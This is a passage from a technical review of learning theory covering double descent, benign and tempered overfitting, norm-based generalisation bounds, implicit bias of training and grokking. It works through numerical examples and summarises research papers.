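The prediction of a linear fit is a weighted sum of the training targets. For the input (1, 0, 0), the two-example fit multiplies the targets 4 and 5 by 2/3 and −1/3. The three-example fit multiplies 4, 5 and 9.13 by 101, 100 and −100, which gives −9. If every target carries independent noise of variance σ², the noise in a prediction has variance σ² times the sum of the squared multipliers, which is about 0.56σ² for the two-example fit and 30,200σ² for the three-example fit. If the three-example fit also uses the fourth feature from earlier, set to zero in the new input, the multipliers are about 0.67, −0.33 and −0.003, almost the same as with two examples.

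Statisticians use the same sums to measure how flexible a fit is. They add up the squared multipliers for the predictions on all n training inputs and call the total the effective number of parameters, or effective degrees of freedom. For ordinary least squares with at most n features, this total equals the number of features, d. A ridge penalty lowers it, from 2 to about 0.8 in the two-example case with λ = 1.

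The count is n for every exact fit, because the prediction on a training input gives that input's own target a multiplier of 1 and every other target a multiplier of 0. Adding features does not change this count, so it cannot explain a falling error. Curth and colleagues therefore sum the squared multipliers for each new input, average these sums over the new inputs, and multiply by n. For independent, equal-variance features past the threshold, the derivation above implies that this new count approaches n/(γ − 1). It is 10n at γ = 1.1, n at γ = 2 and n/9 at γ = 10, so it falls by a factor of 90 while the number of weights grows about ninefold.

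Their main argument is that the second descent comes from counting parameters along two different axes. The minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions as finding the principal components of the training features, the directions in which they vary, and then fitting ordinary least squares with one weight per component. Up to d = n, each new feature adds a component and so another fitted weight. Past d = n, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and new features only improve the components.

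Curth and colleagues tested this by repeating an experiment from the 2019 paper, which used 10,000 handwritten digits and up to many more random features than that, and by changing the two quantities separately:

- With the number of extra features fixed, the test error followed the traditional U shape as they added components.
- With the number of components fixed, the error fell and then levelled off as they added features.

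The double-descent curve joins part of the curve for adding components to part of the curve for adding features, and the two parts meet at d = n. Switching from components to features at a different point moved the peak or made it disappear, and switching several times produced several peaks. Some of these models never fitted the training data exactly. The 2019 experiments with decision trees contain a similar switch, since they first added leaves to one tree and then added more trees.

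The test errors again formed U-shaped curves when plotted against the effective number of parameters on new inputs. This is partly by construction, because the effective number is proportional to the noise in the predictions. It does not measure the other source of error, the part of β that the fit misses. In the table above, the effective number is n at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, but the errors are 0.25 and 0.75.

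The argument convincingly explains why the curve turns, and it is consistent with the small-eigenvalue account, since extra features also make the components better conditioned. The peak can still do harm, because anyone who adds features one by one and solves for the minimum-norm exact fit passes through n = d, where the effective number of parameters grows sharply. Curth and colleagues limited their claims to methods other than deep networks.

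### The peak in 2026

Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, found the peak in a quantum version of the extreme learning machine. An untrained quantum circuit turns each input into d measured values, and the minimum-norm solution maps these values to the target. On real data sets of house prices, diabetes and stock-market orders, the error peaked near d/n = 1 at every circuit depth they tried. Each feature is an average over repeated measurements, so fewer measurements make it noisier. This noise adds a positive amount to the diagonal of the features' covariance matrix, much as a ridge penalty does, and in simulations it lowered the peak. It also suppressed a second peak, away from d/n = 1, caused by strongly correlated features. Too much noise makes the predictions worse.

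Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found the peak when reconstructing global sea-surface temperatures from a few sensors. They described each weekly map of 44,219 points as a weighted combination of 100 fixed patterns. Each sensor supplied one equation, and the 100 weights were the unknowns. With carefully placed sensors, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix fell to about 10⁻⁷ as the number of sensors reached 100, and the typical error jumped to about ten times the natural variation in the data. With randomly placed sensors, the typical error exceeded a hundred times that variation, and a single badly placed sensor had already caused a spike at 24 sensors.

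In all of Klishin and colleagues' tests, a penalty based on how much each pattern usually varies removed the spikes. Removing everything that acts as noise, meaning the measurement errors and the part of the temperature map that the 100 patterns cannot express, also did so. Engineers in this field commonly use as many sensors as patterns. Klishin and colleagues identify this as the worst possible choice and recommend using fewer sensors together with the penalty.

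## When fitting noisy data exactly does little harm, 2019 to 2026

When the features have equal variance, as in the previous section, raising d far past the peak at d = n makes the noise nearly harmless but also loses most of the signal. The errors from noise and from lost signal can both be small if the features vary much more in some directions than in others. The weights then fit every noisy target exactly and still predict almost as well as the true weights. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) named this benign overfitting and worked out when it happens.

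### Two effective ranks

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features along their principal components. Bartlett and colleagues set aside the k strongest directions and describe the rest, the tail, by two effective ranks:

rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …).

Both ranks equal the number of tail directions if all tail variances are equal, and are smaller otherwise. For example, if the tail has 100 directions, one with variance 1 and 99 with variance 0.01, r₀ is about 2.0 and R₀ about 3.9.

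Now let k be the smallest number for which rₖ is at least a fixed multiple of n. If k is a small enough fraction of n, noise of variance σ² adds an error of

σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ),

up to constant factors. Bartlett and colleagues proved this as both an upper and a lower bound, assuming that the features along different components are independent and rarely take extreme values. The first term is the usual price of estimating k weights from n examples. The second is small only if the tail has far more directions than there are examples. If no small enough k exists, the noise adds at least a constant fraction of σ².

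### A worked case

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the features have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.0001 in another 100,000. Then k = 10, and both effective ranks of the tail are 100,000. The noise term is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02, so the noise adds about 2 per cent of its variance to the error.

The Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ is the sum of a part from the strong directions and a part from the weak ones. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is a sum of 100,000 squares that average 0.0001, or about 10. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of 100,000 products that are as often negative as positive, and its typical size is 0.03. The weak part is therefore close to 10 times the identity matrix, with eigenvalues between about 8 and 12. Ridge regression adds λ times the identity matrix, so the minimum-norm solution fits the strong directions almost exactly as ridge regression with λ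 = 10 would. The strong weights are about 1 per cent too small, which adds an error equal to 0.01 per cent of the signal's variance.

The weak weights fit whatever the strong weights don't. If one target is wrong by 1, they shift the prediction for that example by almost 1. The inner product of that example's weak features with themselves is 10, but with a new input's weak features it is only about 0.03, so the new input's prediction shifts by about 0.003. A thousand independent errors of this kind add about 1,000 × 0.003², or 1 per cent of the noise variance. The other 1 per cent comes from estimating the ten strong weights.

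A model can retain all the noise in its training targets and pass on very little of it to its predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that all classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly retain the same amount of information about the noise. They differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs. On 4,096 artificial examples with 10 or 20 per cent of the labels flipped, a random forest and a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example both fitted the training labels almost perfectly. The forest's error rate was 0.5 percentage points above the best possible, and the copying rule's was 12.5 points above it.

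The effective ranks do not determine the constants, but they can be calculated with an established approximation, which *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) uses throughout. The approximation gives direction i a share vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ), with κ chosen so that the shares add up to n. If D is the sum of the squared shares, the noise adds σ²D/(n − D). In the worked case κ is 0.01, the shares are 0.99 for strong directions and 0.0099 for weak ones, and D is 19.6, which again gives 2 per cent. The table applies the formula to variations of this case. Where a variation has strong directions, they hold all of the signal.

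| Features | Examples | Error from noise, relative to σ² | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong directions only (no exact fit) | 1,000 | 1% | none |
| 10 strong, 100,000 weak of variance 0.0001 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 strong, 2,000 weak of variance 0.005 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.005% |
| 10 strong, 100,000 weak of variance 0.0001 | 50,000 | 100% | under 0.001% |
| 100,010 of equal variance | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |

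With 2,000 weak directions, the total weak variance is still 10, but there are only two directions per example, too few to dilute the noise. The row with 50,000 examples has the same features as the worked case but 50 times as much data, and the noise does 50 times as much harm because n is approaching d. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on both the features and the sample size. In the equal-variance case, the noise is harmless, but the solution learns almost nothing. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) gives a similar result for a wider family of norms, where its sufficient conditions for benign overfitting with equal variances cover only signals that shrink to zero.

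### Where the signal has to lie

The worked case puts the signal in the strong directions, and its result depends on that choice. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, proved that the minimum-norm solution does not estimate signal in the tail, meaning the weak directions, so all of that signal becomes error. If the target in the worked case depended on one of the weak directions, the solution would miss 99.99 per cent of the signal. Multiplying that feature by 100 would raise its variance to 1 and make it an eleventh strong direction. The solution would then miss only 0.01 per cent of the signal, and the error from noise would rise by only 0.1 per cent of the noise variance. A backbone can help a last layer in this way, by enlarging the features that matter for the task.

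Tsigler and Bartlett also showed that an explicit ridge penalty λ adds to the penalty from the tail. The tail's penalty alone can be too large, in which case a negative λ improves the predictions. In the worked case this happens when the signal's variance is more than about 100 times the noise variance.

Small weights can also be wrong when there is no noise. In the small example, with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 4 and 5, suppose the third feature marks a background, such as grass, that has no effect on the target. The true weights, (4, 5, 0), fit both examples, but the minimum-norm solution is (1, 2, 3), which puts the largest weight on the background. Because the background appears in both examples, a weight on it raises both predictions, and the squared norm is 14 instead of 41. For an example with only the background, (0, 0, 1), the minimum-norm solution predicts 3 instead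 of 0. Adding that example to the training data with target 0 would make (4, 5, 0) the only exact fit.

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes this effect as signal "bleeding" into spurious features. The minimum-norm solution spreads out the signal in the targets as well as the noise. *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (Transtrum, Hart and colleagues, 2024) splits the error into three parts. One comes from features the model lacks, one from weights that the data leave undetermined, and one from missing features whose effects the fit attributes to the features it has. The second part generally grows as the model gains features. It accounts for all the error in the background example, because the difference between the true weights and the solution, (3, 3, −3), lies in the null space. Much of this analysis needs only the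 features, so an engineer can do it before collecting any targets.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Bartlett and colleagues studied the case where the number of features can grow with the number of examples. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues kept the task fixed and let only the number of examples grow, which is closer to how people collect data. They sorted methods by the limit of the test error as the number of examples grows.

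| Class | Limit of the test error | Kernel regression without a penalty | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest possible | variances falling like 1/(i·(log i)^α), α > 1 | some distance-weighted averages of the targets |
| Tempered | higher, but finite and better than guessing | variances falling like i^(−α), α > 1; Laplace kernel | copying the nearest example |
| Catastrophic | infinite, or equal to random guessing for classes | variances falling faster than any power; Gaussian kernel | exact fits at n = d |

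Kernel regression without a penalty is the minimum-norm solution with a possibly infinite number of features, so the effective ranks apply to it. If the variances fall like i^(−α), the tail after k directions has an effective rank rₖ of about k/(α − 1). For rₖ to reach a fixed multiple of n, k must grow in proportion to n, so k/n does not shrink toward zero. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that the test error, including the noise in the new targets, approaches ασ², so fitting the noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the error. Their derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, and their experiments with artificial power-law features agreed with the result.

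The Laplace kernel, whose value falls exponentially with the distance between two inputs, has α = 1 + 1/m for inputs with m dimensions. Fitting the noise then adds σ²/m to the error, which is 10 per cent of the noise variance when m = 10. On a sphere, infinitely wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime have the same α. The Gaussian kernel is smoother, and its variances fall much faster. In the experiments, its error kept growing as examples were added. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no common kernel whose variances fall slowly enough for the fit to be benign in a fixed number of dimensions.

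Tempered overfitting can be acceptable when there is little noise. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) restates the known result that, as the training set grows, the error rate of the rule that copies the nearest example approaches at most twice the lowest possible rate. If the best possible classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the nearest-example rule's error rate approaches at most 2 per cent.

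### Trained networks

Mallinar and colleagues also trained whole networks on data with some labels flipped. A large residual network trained to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 fitted all the wrong labels. It showed tempered overfitting, since its test error rose roughly in line with the share of flipped labels and larger training sets did not remove the effect. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, networks approached zero test error despite the wrong labels when training was stopped early, but not when it continued until they fitted every label. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives a tempered lower bound on test error for deep networks that fit corrupted labels, proportional to the share of corrupted labels.

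Late training does not always reduce test accuracy, though. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels, using squared loss and no weight decay. Small or shallow networks, and networks with fixed features, got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars' labels. Large, deep convolutional networks hardly got worse, and their best test results came after they had predicted every random label correctly. The pattern was the same when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. This does not show that those networks are benign in Mallinar and colleagues' sense, because wrong labels can lower a network's accuracy even when stopping early would not help. But it conflicts with the view that the best stopping time always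 comes before the noise is fitted.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced the behaviour in a kernel model, for artificial labels that either follow a linear rule or are random. When the number of examples and the input dimension are both large, the nonlinear part of the kernel mainly adds a constant to the diagonal of the Gram matrix, as the weak directions do in the worked case. This constant acts as a built-in penalty. If it is too small, the test error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping helps. If it is too large, the test error keeps falling until the fit is exact but ends higher than it would with a better kernel. At one value in between, the exact fit has a lower test error than every earlier stopping point and every other kernel in the family. How a deep network would arrive at this balance is still an open question.

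### The features of real networks

Training a backbone changes the variances of its features, and some of these changes affect the error from noise far more than others. Imanov and colleagues proved that changing k directions, by any amount, changes D/n by at most 3k/n. Directions with variances near κ have the most influence. In the worked case, raising ten weak directions to a variance of 1,000 increases the error from noise from 2 to only 3 per cent of σ². Raising 1,000 of them from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is κ, instead increases it to 19 per cent, although 99 per cent of the weak directions do not change.

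Imanov and colleagues also tested this on 3,000 random ReLU features of small images of handwritten digits, with 300 training examples. Fitting simulated noise added about 1.3 times the noise variance σ² to the error, whereas the same number of equal-variance features would have added 0.11 times σ². The variances of these features evidently fall too fast for benign overfitting. Multiplying the variances of the top five directions by 1,000 made no difference, as the formula predicts. Doing the same to the top 20 raised the error from noise to about 3.4 times σ², although the formula predicted no change. They attribute this failure to dependence between the strong and weak directions of real data, which the theory assumes are independent. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) also warns that results for Gaussian data may not carry over to other data, but for solutions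 that minimise other norms.

Pretrained backbones seem to meet the condition on the signal. Wang and Zhang (*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, 2026) took features from three image networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The first 40 principal components held about 99 per cent of the differences between the class averages, although the first 60 held only 59 to 73 per cent of the total variance.

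The weak directions still did harm. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, a last layer trained on all 1,280 features of EfficientNet-B0 classified 49 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for one trained on about 60 principal components. With clean labels, the full set of features gave 89 per cent. There was about a quarter of a feature per example, compared with 100 weak directions per example in the worked case, so the weak directions could fit some of the noise but not dilute it. Wang and Zhang used cross-entropy with a ridge penalty, so they did not test the minimum-norm solution itself. When they tuned the penalty on clean validation images, the full set of features reached 86 per cent, slightly better than the best selection of components. In a single trial with a partly retrained backbone, dropping the weak components did not help.

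### Scaling laws when features are rare

Even without noise, a minimum-norm last layer can only learn from features that its examples contain. Sous and Winer built a model of this to explain scaling laws, the power laws that relate a network's error to its size and its amount of data. In their model, coordinate j of an input is nonzero with probability j^−(α₁+1), and its size when nonzero is j^−(α₂+1)/2. The target is a random linear function of all the coordinates. The backbone randomly mixes the coordinates into d features, and the last layer is the minimum-norm solution.

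For α₁ = 1, coordinate j appears in one input in j², so n examples show only the first √n or so coordinates reliably. The model cannot learn weights for the rest, and their total variance becomes the error. For positive α₁ in general, the test error behaves like

d^−(α₁+α₂+1) + n^−(α₁+α₂+1)/(α₁+1).

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.3, the exponents are 2.3 for features and 1.15 for examples, so doubling the features divides the first term by about 5, while doubling the examples divides the second by only 2.2. The two exponents are equal if every coordinate is always active. Test error peaks where d matches the number of coordinates that appear in the examples, about 177 for 10,000 examples, rather than at d = n.

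Sous and Winer assume that the computation needed for training is n·d times the smaller of n and d. For α₁ = 1, the best use of 16 times as much computation is then to double the number of features and quadruple the number of examples. Simulations with many values of n and d fell on a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts. With random ReLU features, the exponents were closer together, at about 1.5 for features and 1.2 for examples. With dense inputs, an exponent of about 1.5 fitted both. All of these experiments used noise-free targets. Sous and Winer expect noise to add a floor to the error, with the error from the shortage of rare features remaining on top of it.

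## Whether small weights explain good predictions, 1998 to 2026

Training can be biased toward small weights even when they predict badly, so this bias doesn't by itself explain good predictions. The bias is exact for a last layer on fixed features when gradient descent starts from zero. In the previous section's background example, training ends at (1, 2, 3), although the larger true weights, (4, 5, 0), fit the data equally well.

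### The argument for size

Peter Bartlett argued in 1998 that the size of a network's weights matters more than their number. For networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, he proved a bound on test error that depends on the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit but not on the number of units. In 2014, Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro found that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks that could already fit all the training data. Since the number of weights evidently did not limit these networks, they suggested that the norm of the weights did.

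The simplest bound of this kind covers linear models with weights of length at most M and feature vectors of length at most c. Its proof measures how well such a model can fit n random targets s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1. The average product of target and prediction is

(1/n) Σ sᵢ(w·xᵢ) = w·(Σ sᵢxᵢ)/n,

which is at most M/n times the length of Σ sᵢxᵢ. Because the signs are random, the vectors partly cancel, and their sum typically has a length of at most c√n. The model can therefore match random targets only to the extent of Mc/√n, however many features it has. A standard theorem turns this into a guarantee. With high probability, a model that fits n targets of ±1 exactly has an error rate on new inputs of at most about 2Mc/√n. With 60,000 examples and feature vectors of length 1, the guarantee is worth something only if the weights are shorter than about 120. For deep networks, the bounds replace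 M with the product of the layers' largest singular values, times a measure of how far the weights have moved from their start.

### Norms that grow while test error falls

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* computed the minimum-norm exact fit to the MNIST training data with a kernel method. The weights had a norm of about 220, and the test error was 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the test error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm to about 390. With feature vectors of length 1, the guarantee above would put no useful limit on the test error in either case.

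This comparison changes the features along with the weights, and comparing norms across different features means little. In the small example, multiplying one feature by ten changed which exact fit has the smallest norm. The same paper reports the opposite pattern among exact fits on the same features. A fit constructed to predict badly, for instance by also fitting random labels on the test images, has a norm much larger than the minimum.

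Noisy labels raise the norm even when the features stay the same. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* proved this for the Gaussian kernel. If the labels contain noise, any function that fits them with a fixed margin has a norm of at least

a·e^(b·n^(1/m)),

where m is the number of input dimensions and a and b are constants. Functions of norm at most M can fit arbitrary labels on only about (log M)^m points, whereas fitting noisy labels means fitting arbitrary ones on a number of points proportional to n. Most bounds for kernel methods contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they grow without limit as data accumulate.

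In the paper's experiments, test error did not track the norm. In an artificial data set with two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions, corrupting 1 per cent of the labels raised the norm more than tenfold, but test error stayed at about 1 per cent, the best possible. In a second data set, the classes overlapped enough that even the best classifier was wrong 15.9 per cent of the time, and extra label noise barely changed the norm. A large norm can eventually do harm, though. Mallinar and colleagues later found that the Gaussian kernel's test error keeps growing as noisy examples accumulate.

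The worked case from the previous section shows how the norm can grow with little effect on the error. It has 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, each weak one with variance 0.0001, for a total of 10. Fitting noise of variance σ² with the weak weights adds about 1,000σ²/10 = 100σ² to the squared norm, but only about 0.01σ² to the error. Equal weights on weak and strong directions contribute equally to the squared norm, but the one on the weak direction adds 10,000 times less variance to the predictions.

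Norms can also grow when the labels are clean. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers of MNIST images. They used cross-entropy, updated the weights after each image, and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The table gives the effect of ten times as much data, calculated from the power laws they fitted.

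| Quantity | Grows like | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from their start | at least n^0.4 | rises by a factor of 2.5 or more |
| Product of the layers' largest singular values | n | rises by a factor of 10 |
| Two published norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | rise by a factor of 4.8 or more |

The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the small batch is part of the explanation. The distance still grew with squared loss. Nagarajan and Kolter did not study training with weight decay and say that bounds of this type may still work there.

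Nagarajan and Kolter also raised a deeper objection, to uniform convergence itself. Norm-based bounds rely on uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error for every model in a class at once. They constructed cases, including a linear classifier, where gradient descent finds only models with a test error below some small ε. Even a two-sided bound restricted to those models cannot guarantee a gap smaller than 1 − ε, so it guarantees almost nothing.

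A variation on the worked case shows how this happens. Reversing the sign of every weak feature in the training set, while keeping the targets, gives a mirrored set that is exactly as likely to occur as the original. The minimum-norm fit to the mirrored set predicts new inputs just as well. On the original training set, however, that fit reproduces each target's noise with the wrong sign, so it misses each target by twice the noise and its mean squared error is 4σ². Its error on new noisy targets is about σ². A two-sided bound that covers this fit must therefore allow a gap of about 3σ² between training and test error, and more data of the same kind does not shrink that gap.

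Frederic Koehler, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro found a way round this in 2021 by considering only models that fit the given training set exactly. That leaves out the fit to the mirrored set. For Gaussian features with few strong directions, they proved that, with high probability, every exact fit of length at most M has a test error of at most about

M² × (total variance of the weak directions)/n,

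where the test error includes the noise in new targets. In the worked case, M² is multiplied by 10/1,000 = 0.01. The minimum-norm solution is at most about ‖β‖ + 10σ long, where β holds the true weights, so its test error is at most about (0.1‖β‖ + σ)². With ‖β‖ = σ = 1 this is 1.21, and the actual test error is about 1.02. When overfitting is benign, the bound approaches σ², the lowest possible error.

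So a norm argument can explain good predictions on noisy data if it also uses the variances of the features. For weights that fit the data exactly, doubling the norm quadruples this bound on the error. Comparing the norms of two different backbones, as in the MNIST experiment, is uninformative unless one also knows how their features vary.

### Where training does not find the smallest fit

The claim that training prefers small weights has its own problems when the outputs are not linear in the weights. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) studied how training completes a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (u, 1) and (1, 0), where the data fix three entries and leave u free. Gradient descent on the four entries themselves, starting from zero, would leave u at 0, which gives the smallest Frobenius norm. Razin and Cohen instead wrote the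 matrix as a product of two or more matrices and trained those, as in a linear network with several layers. Gunasekar and co-workers had conjectured that such training also minimises a norm, the sum of the singular values.

With very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of the product keeps its sign during training. Half of all random starts give a positive determinant, but every exact solution has determinant u·0 − 1·1 = −1. From a positive start, training can therefore approach zero loss but never reach an exact solution. A positive determinant requires u times the bottom-right entry to exceed the product of the other two entries, which is close to 1 when the loss is small. When the loss (half the sum of squared errors) has fallen to 0.0001, the bottom-right entry is at most 0.014, so u is at least about 70. As the loss goes to zero, u and every norm of the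 matrix grow without limit, while the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero and the matrix approaches rank one. Razin and Cohen suggest that such training favours low rank, and they found a similar tendency in experiments on a class of nonlinear networks.

The norm grows without limit only because the observed entry is exactly 0. If that entry were 0.1, u would only have to reach 10 or more. At u = 10 the matrix has rank one and a Frobenius norm of about 10.1, still about seven times the minimum. The argument also does not cover the half of random starts with a negative determinant.

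Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, examined a single neuron with output ReLU(w·x). Their three training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, g, g), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any positive g, the weights (5, −1, s) fit exactly whenever s ≤ 0, and the shortest of these has s = 0. Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero, ends with s at about −0.04 for g = 1, −0.11 for g = 2 and −0.21 for g = 5. At first the neuron's output on the third input is positive, and correcting it pushes the third weight below zero. Once that output reaches zero, the third input no longer contributes to the gradient, so the third weight stops changing.

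If some function R of the weights described this choice, training would always end at the exact fit with the lowest R. Each of these endpoints fits all of these data sets, so R would have to be equal at all of them. Vardi and Shamir extended the argument to all nonzero weight vectors by rotating and rescaling the data. R must therefore be constant across those vectors, so it can't describe a preference for some over others.

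The failure is small, however. The same paper proves that when training starts from zero, the neuron's final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest exact fit, because very small steps never take the weights further from any exact fit. In the example with g = 5, it is less than 0.1 per cent longer. For activation functions that always increase, unlike ReLU, training again reaches the exact fit nearest to its starting point.

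Adding one output weight v gives the network v·ReLU(w·x). Vardi and Shamir argue, partly from simulations, that the only part of training's bias a function of the weights can express for this network is a balance between the layers. Training with very small steps keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so from a start near zero the two layers end up with nearly the same norm, though that norm need not be small. The earlier two-weight network also kept this balance as it went from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.94, 1.06), since the squares differ by 0.24 at both points.

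### The cost of moving away from the smallest fit

The cleanest test of whether the size of the weights matters for prediction compares exact fits on the same features. In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma about adding a random vector from the null space to the minimum-norm solution, for independent Gaussian features of variance one. When n and d are large and d is greater than n, the expected error against the noiseless answer equals the error Hastie and colleagues derived for the minimum-norm solution, plus the expected squared distance from that solution. The random shift is as likely to point towards the true weights as away from them, so its interaction with the existing error averages to zero.

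In the small example, let the true weights be (4, 5, 0) and let the features have equal variance. The minimum-norm solution (1, 2, 3) has an error of 27, the squared length of (3, 3, −3). Shifting it by (3, 3, −3) gives the true weights and an error of 0, and shifting it the opposite way gives an error of 108. These two errors average 54, which is 27 plus the squared length of the shift. The lemma therefore describes the average over shifts in random directions, and a particular larger solution can still have a lower error than the minimum-norm one.

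The assumption of equal variances matters even more. When variances are unequal, each component of a shift adds to the error its square times the variance of the features in that direction. In the worked example, the null space consists almost entirely of low-variance directions, so a random shift of length 1 adds about 0.0001 to the error instead of 1.

Muscarnera and colleagues also trained neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different scales, so that the networks fitted the data with different final norms. The test loss rose roughly as the cube of the norm. Part of this rise may come from the features, since a network that starts with large weights tends to change its features less.

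### Delayed generalisation as a test

Sometimes a network fits its training data almost perfectly but predicts badly on new data until, after much more training, its test accuracy rises sharply. Power and co-workers described this effect, called grokking, in 2022 in networks learning arithmetic. Researchers can use it to test the role of weight size in prediction, because the weights keep changing while the training accuracy stays the same.

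Weight decay produces the same delay in the small example. Suppose gradient descent starts at (10, 10, −10), with a learning rate of 0.5 and λ = 0.01. After ten updates both training predictions are within 0.03 of their targets, but the prediction for (1, 0, 0) is about 10.5. Weight decay then shrinks the null-space part by 0.5 per cent per update. If the right answer is 1, the prediction comes within 0.5 of it after about 600 updates. Doubling the null-space part of the starting weights adds only about 140 updates, because the delay depends on the logarithm of that part's size. Doubling λ halves the delay. If the right answer were 11, the same shrinking would make a good prediction worse.

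Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay in networks follows the same rule. By their formula it is proportional to

(1/r) · log(squared norm when the network has memorised / squared norm when it generalises),

where r is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 97. It saw half of all possible pairs, and the optimiser was AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. In ten runs, test accuracy passed 99 per cent an average of 1,000 updates after training accuracy did. The squared norm was about 3,900 at memorisation in most runs and about 300 after generalisation.

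Over 293 runs on three tasks, the delay varied inversely with the weight decay (R² = 0.97) and with the learning rate (R² = 0.92), and its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. For the ten runs above, the formula with fitted rates predicted an average of 1,251 updates, about a quarter too many. Truong and colleagues also built a procedure to forecast the delay at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of 34.6 per cent over 60 runs.

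Their conclusion that AdamW speeds up the contraction of the squared norm looks wrong. They measured that the squared norm shrank towards its final level by 0.14 per cent per update and compared this with a nominal 0.1 per cent. But weight decay of 0.1 per cent on each weight reduces the squared norm by 0.2 per cent, so the measured contraction is slower than weight decay alone would make it, presumably because the gradient restores some of the norm the network needs to keep fitting its data.

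The experiments are good evidence that weight decay sets the length of the delay. They are weaker evidence that a smaller norm causes the better predictions, because weight decay removes the memorised part of the solution and lowers the norm at the same time. The accompanying theorem, which states that any delay requires a norm gap, does not settle this because its proof assumes a link between norm and prediction, namely that test loss stays higher by a fixed amount as long as the norm exceeds that of the general solution. The proof also treats the network as nearly linear around an exact fit.

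Two of their other results show that a falling norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few selected bits add up to an even number, the network generalised with no delay after memorisation in all 15 runs, and its squared norm was larger at the end than at memorisation. When plain gradient descent on batches replaced AdamW at the same settings, the squared norm fell to about 0.00003 and the network never learned even its training data.

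Muscarnera and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by reducing the norm deliberately. They train without weight decay until the network fits the data, then switch on weight decay and momentum, which is tuned so that the weights approach the small solution as fast as possible without oscillating. In theory, this takes about the square root of the number of updates that gradient descent needs. In the small example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and λ = 0.01, momentum of about 0.86 would eventually shrink the null-space part by about 7 per cent per update instead of 0.5 per cent.

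The method had the best average on all nine synthetic and real benchmarks, although on some its lead was within the spread between runs. Two of the real data sets, both biomedical, were tested with logistic regression, a linear classifier on fixed features, which makes them close to the last-layer problem. On the leukaemia data the method reached 80.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.2 per cent for the best of the four other optimisers. On the TCGA cancer data it reached 97.5 per cent, compared with 89.9. On MNIST, with 10 to 50 images per class, its advantage was largest with the fewest images, as expected if the benefit comes from choosing among many exact fits.

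The comparison may overstate the method's advantage over other optimisers. On modular addition the method reached 95.1 per cent and AdamW 0.0 per cent, whereas AdamW learned the task within 2,200 updates in all ten of Truong and colleagues' runs. The networks differ, but AdamW probably failed in the comparison because it had unsuitable settings or too little time.

The link between small norm and good prediction was weaker in language models. Muscarnera and colleagues trained models with 14 and 38 million parameters on small text collections. Adam could reach a lower norm than their method and still have a higher loss on text held out from training. One reason they give is that rescaling some of a transformer's layers can change its norm without changing its output. The same is true of the two-weight network, where the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input but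 have squared norms of 2 and about 100.

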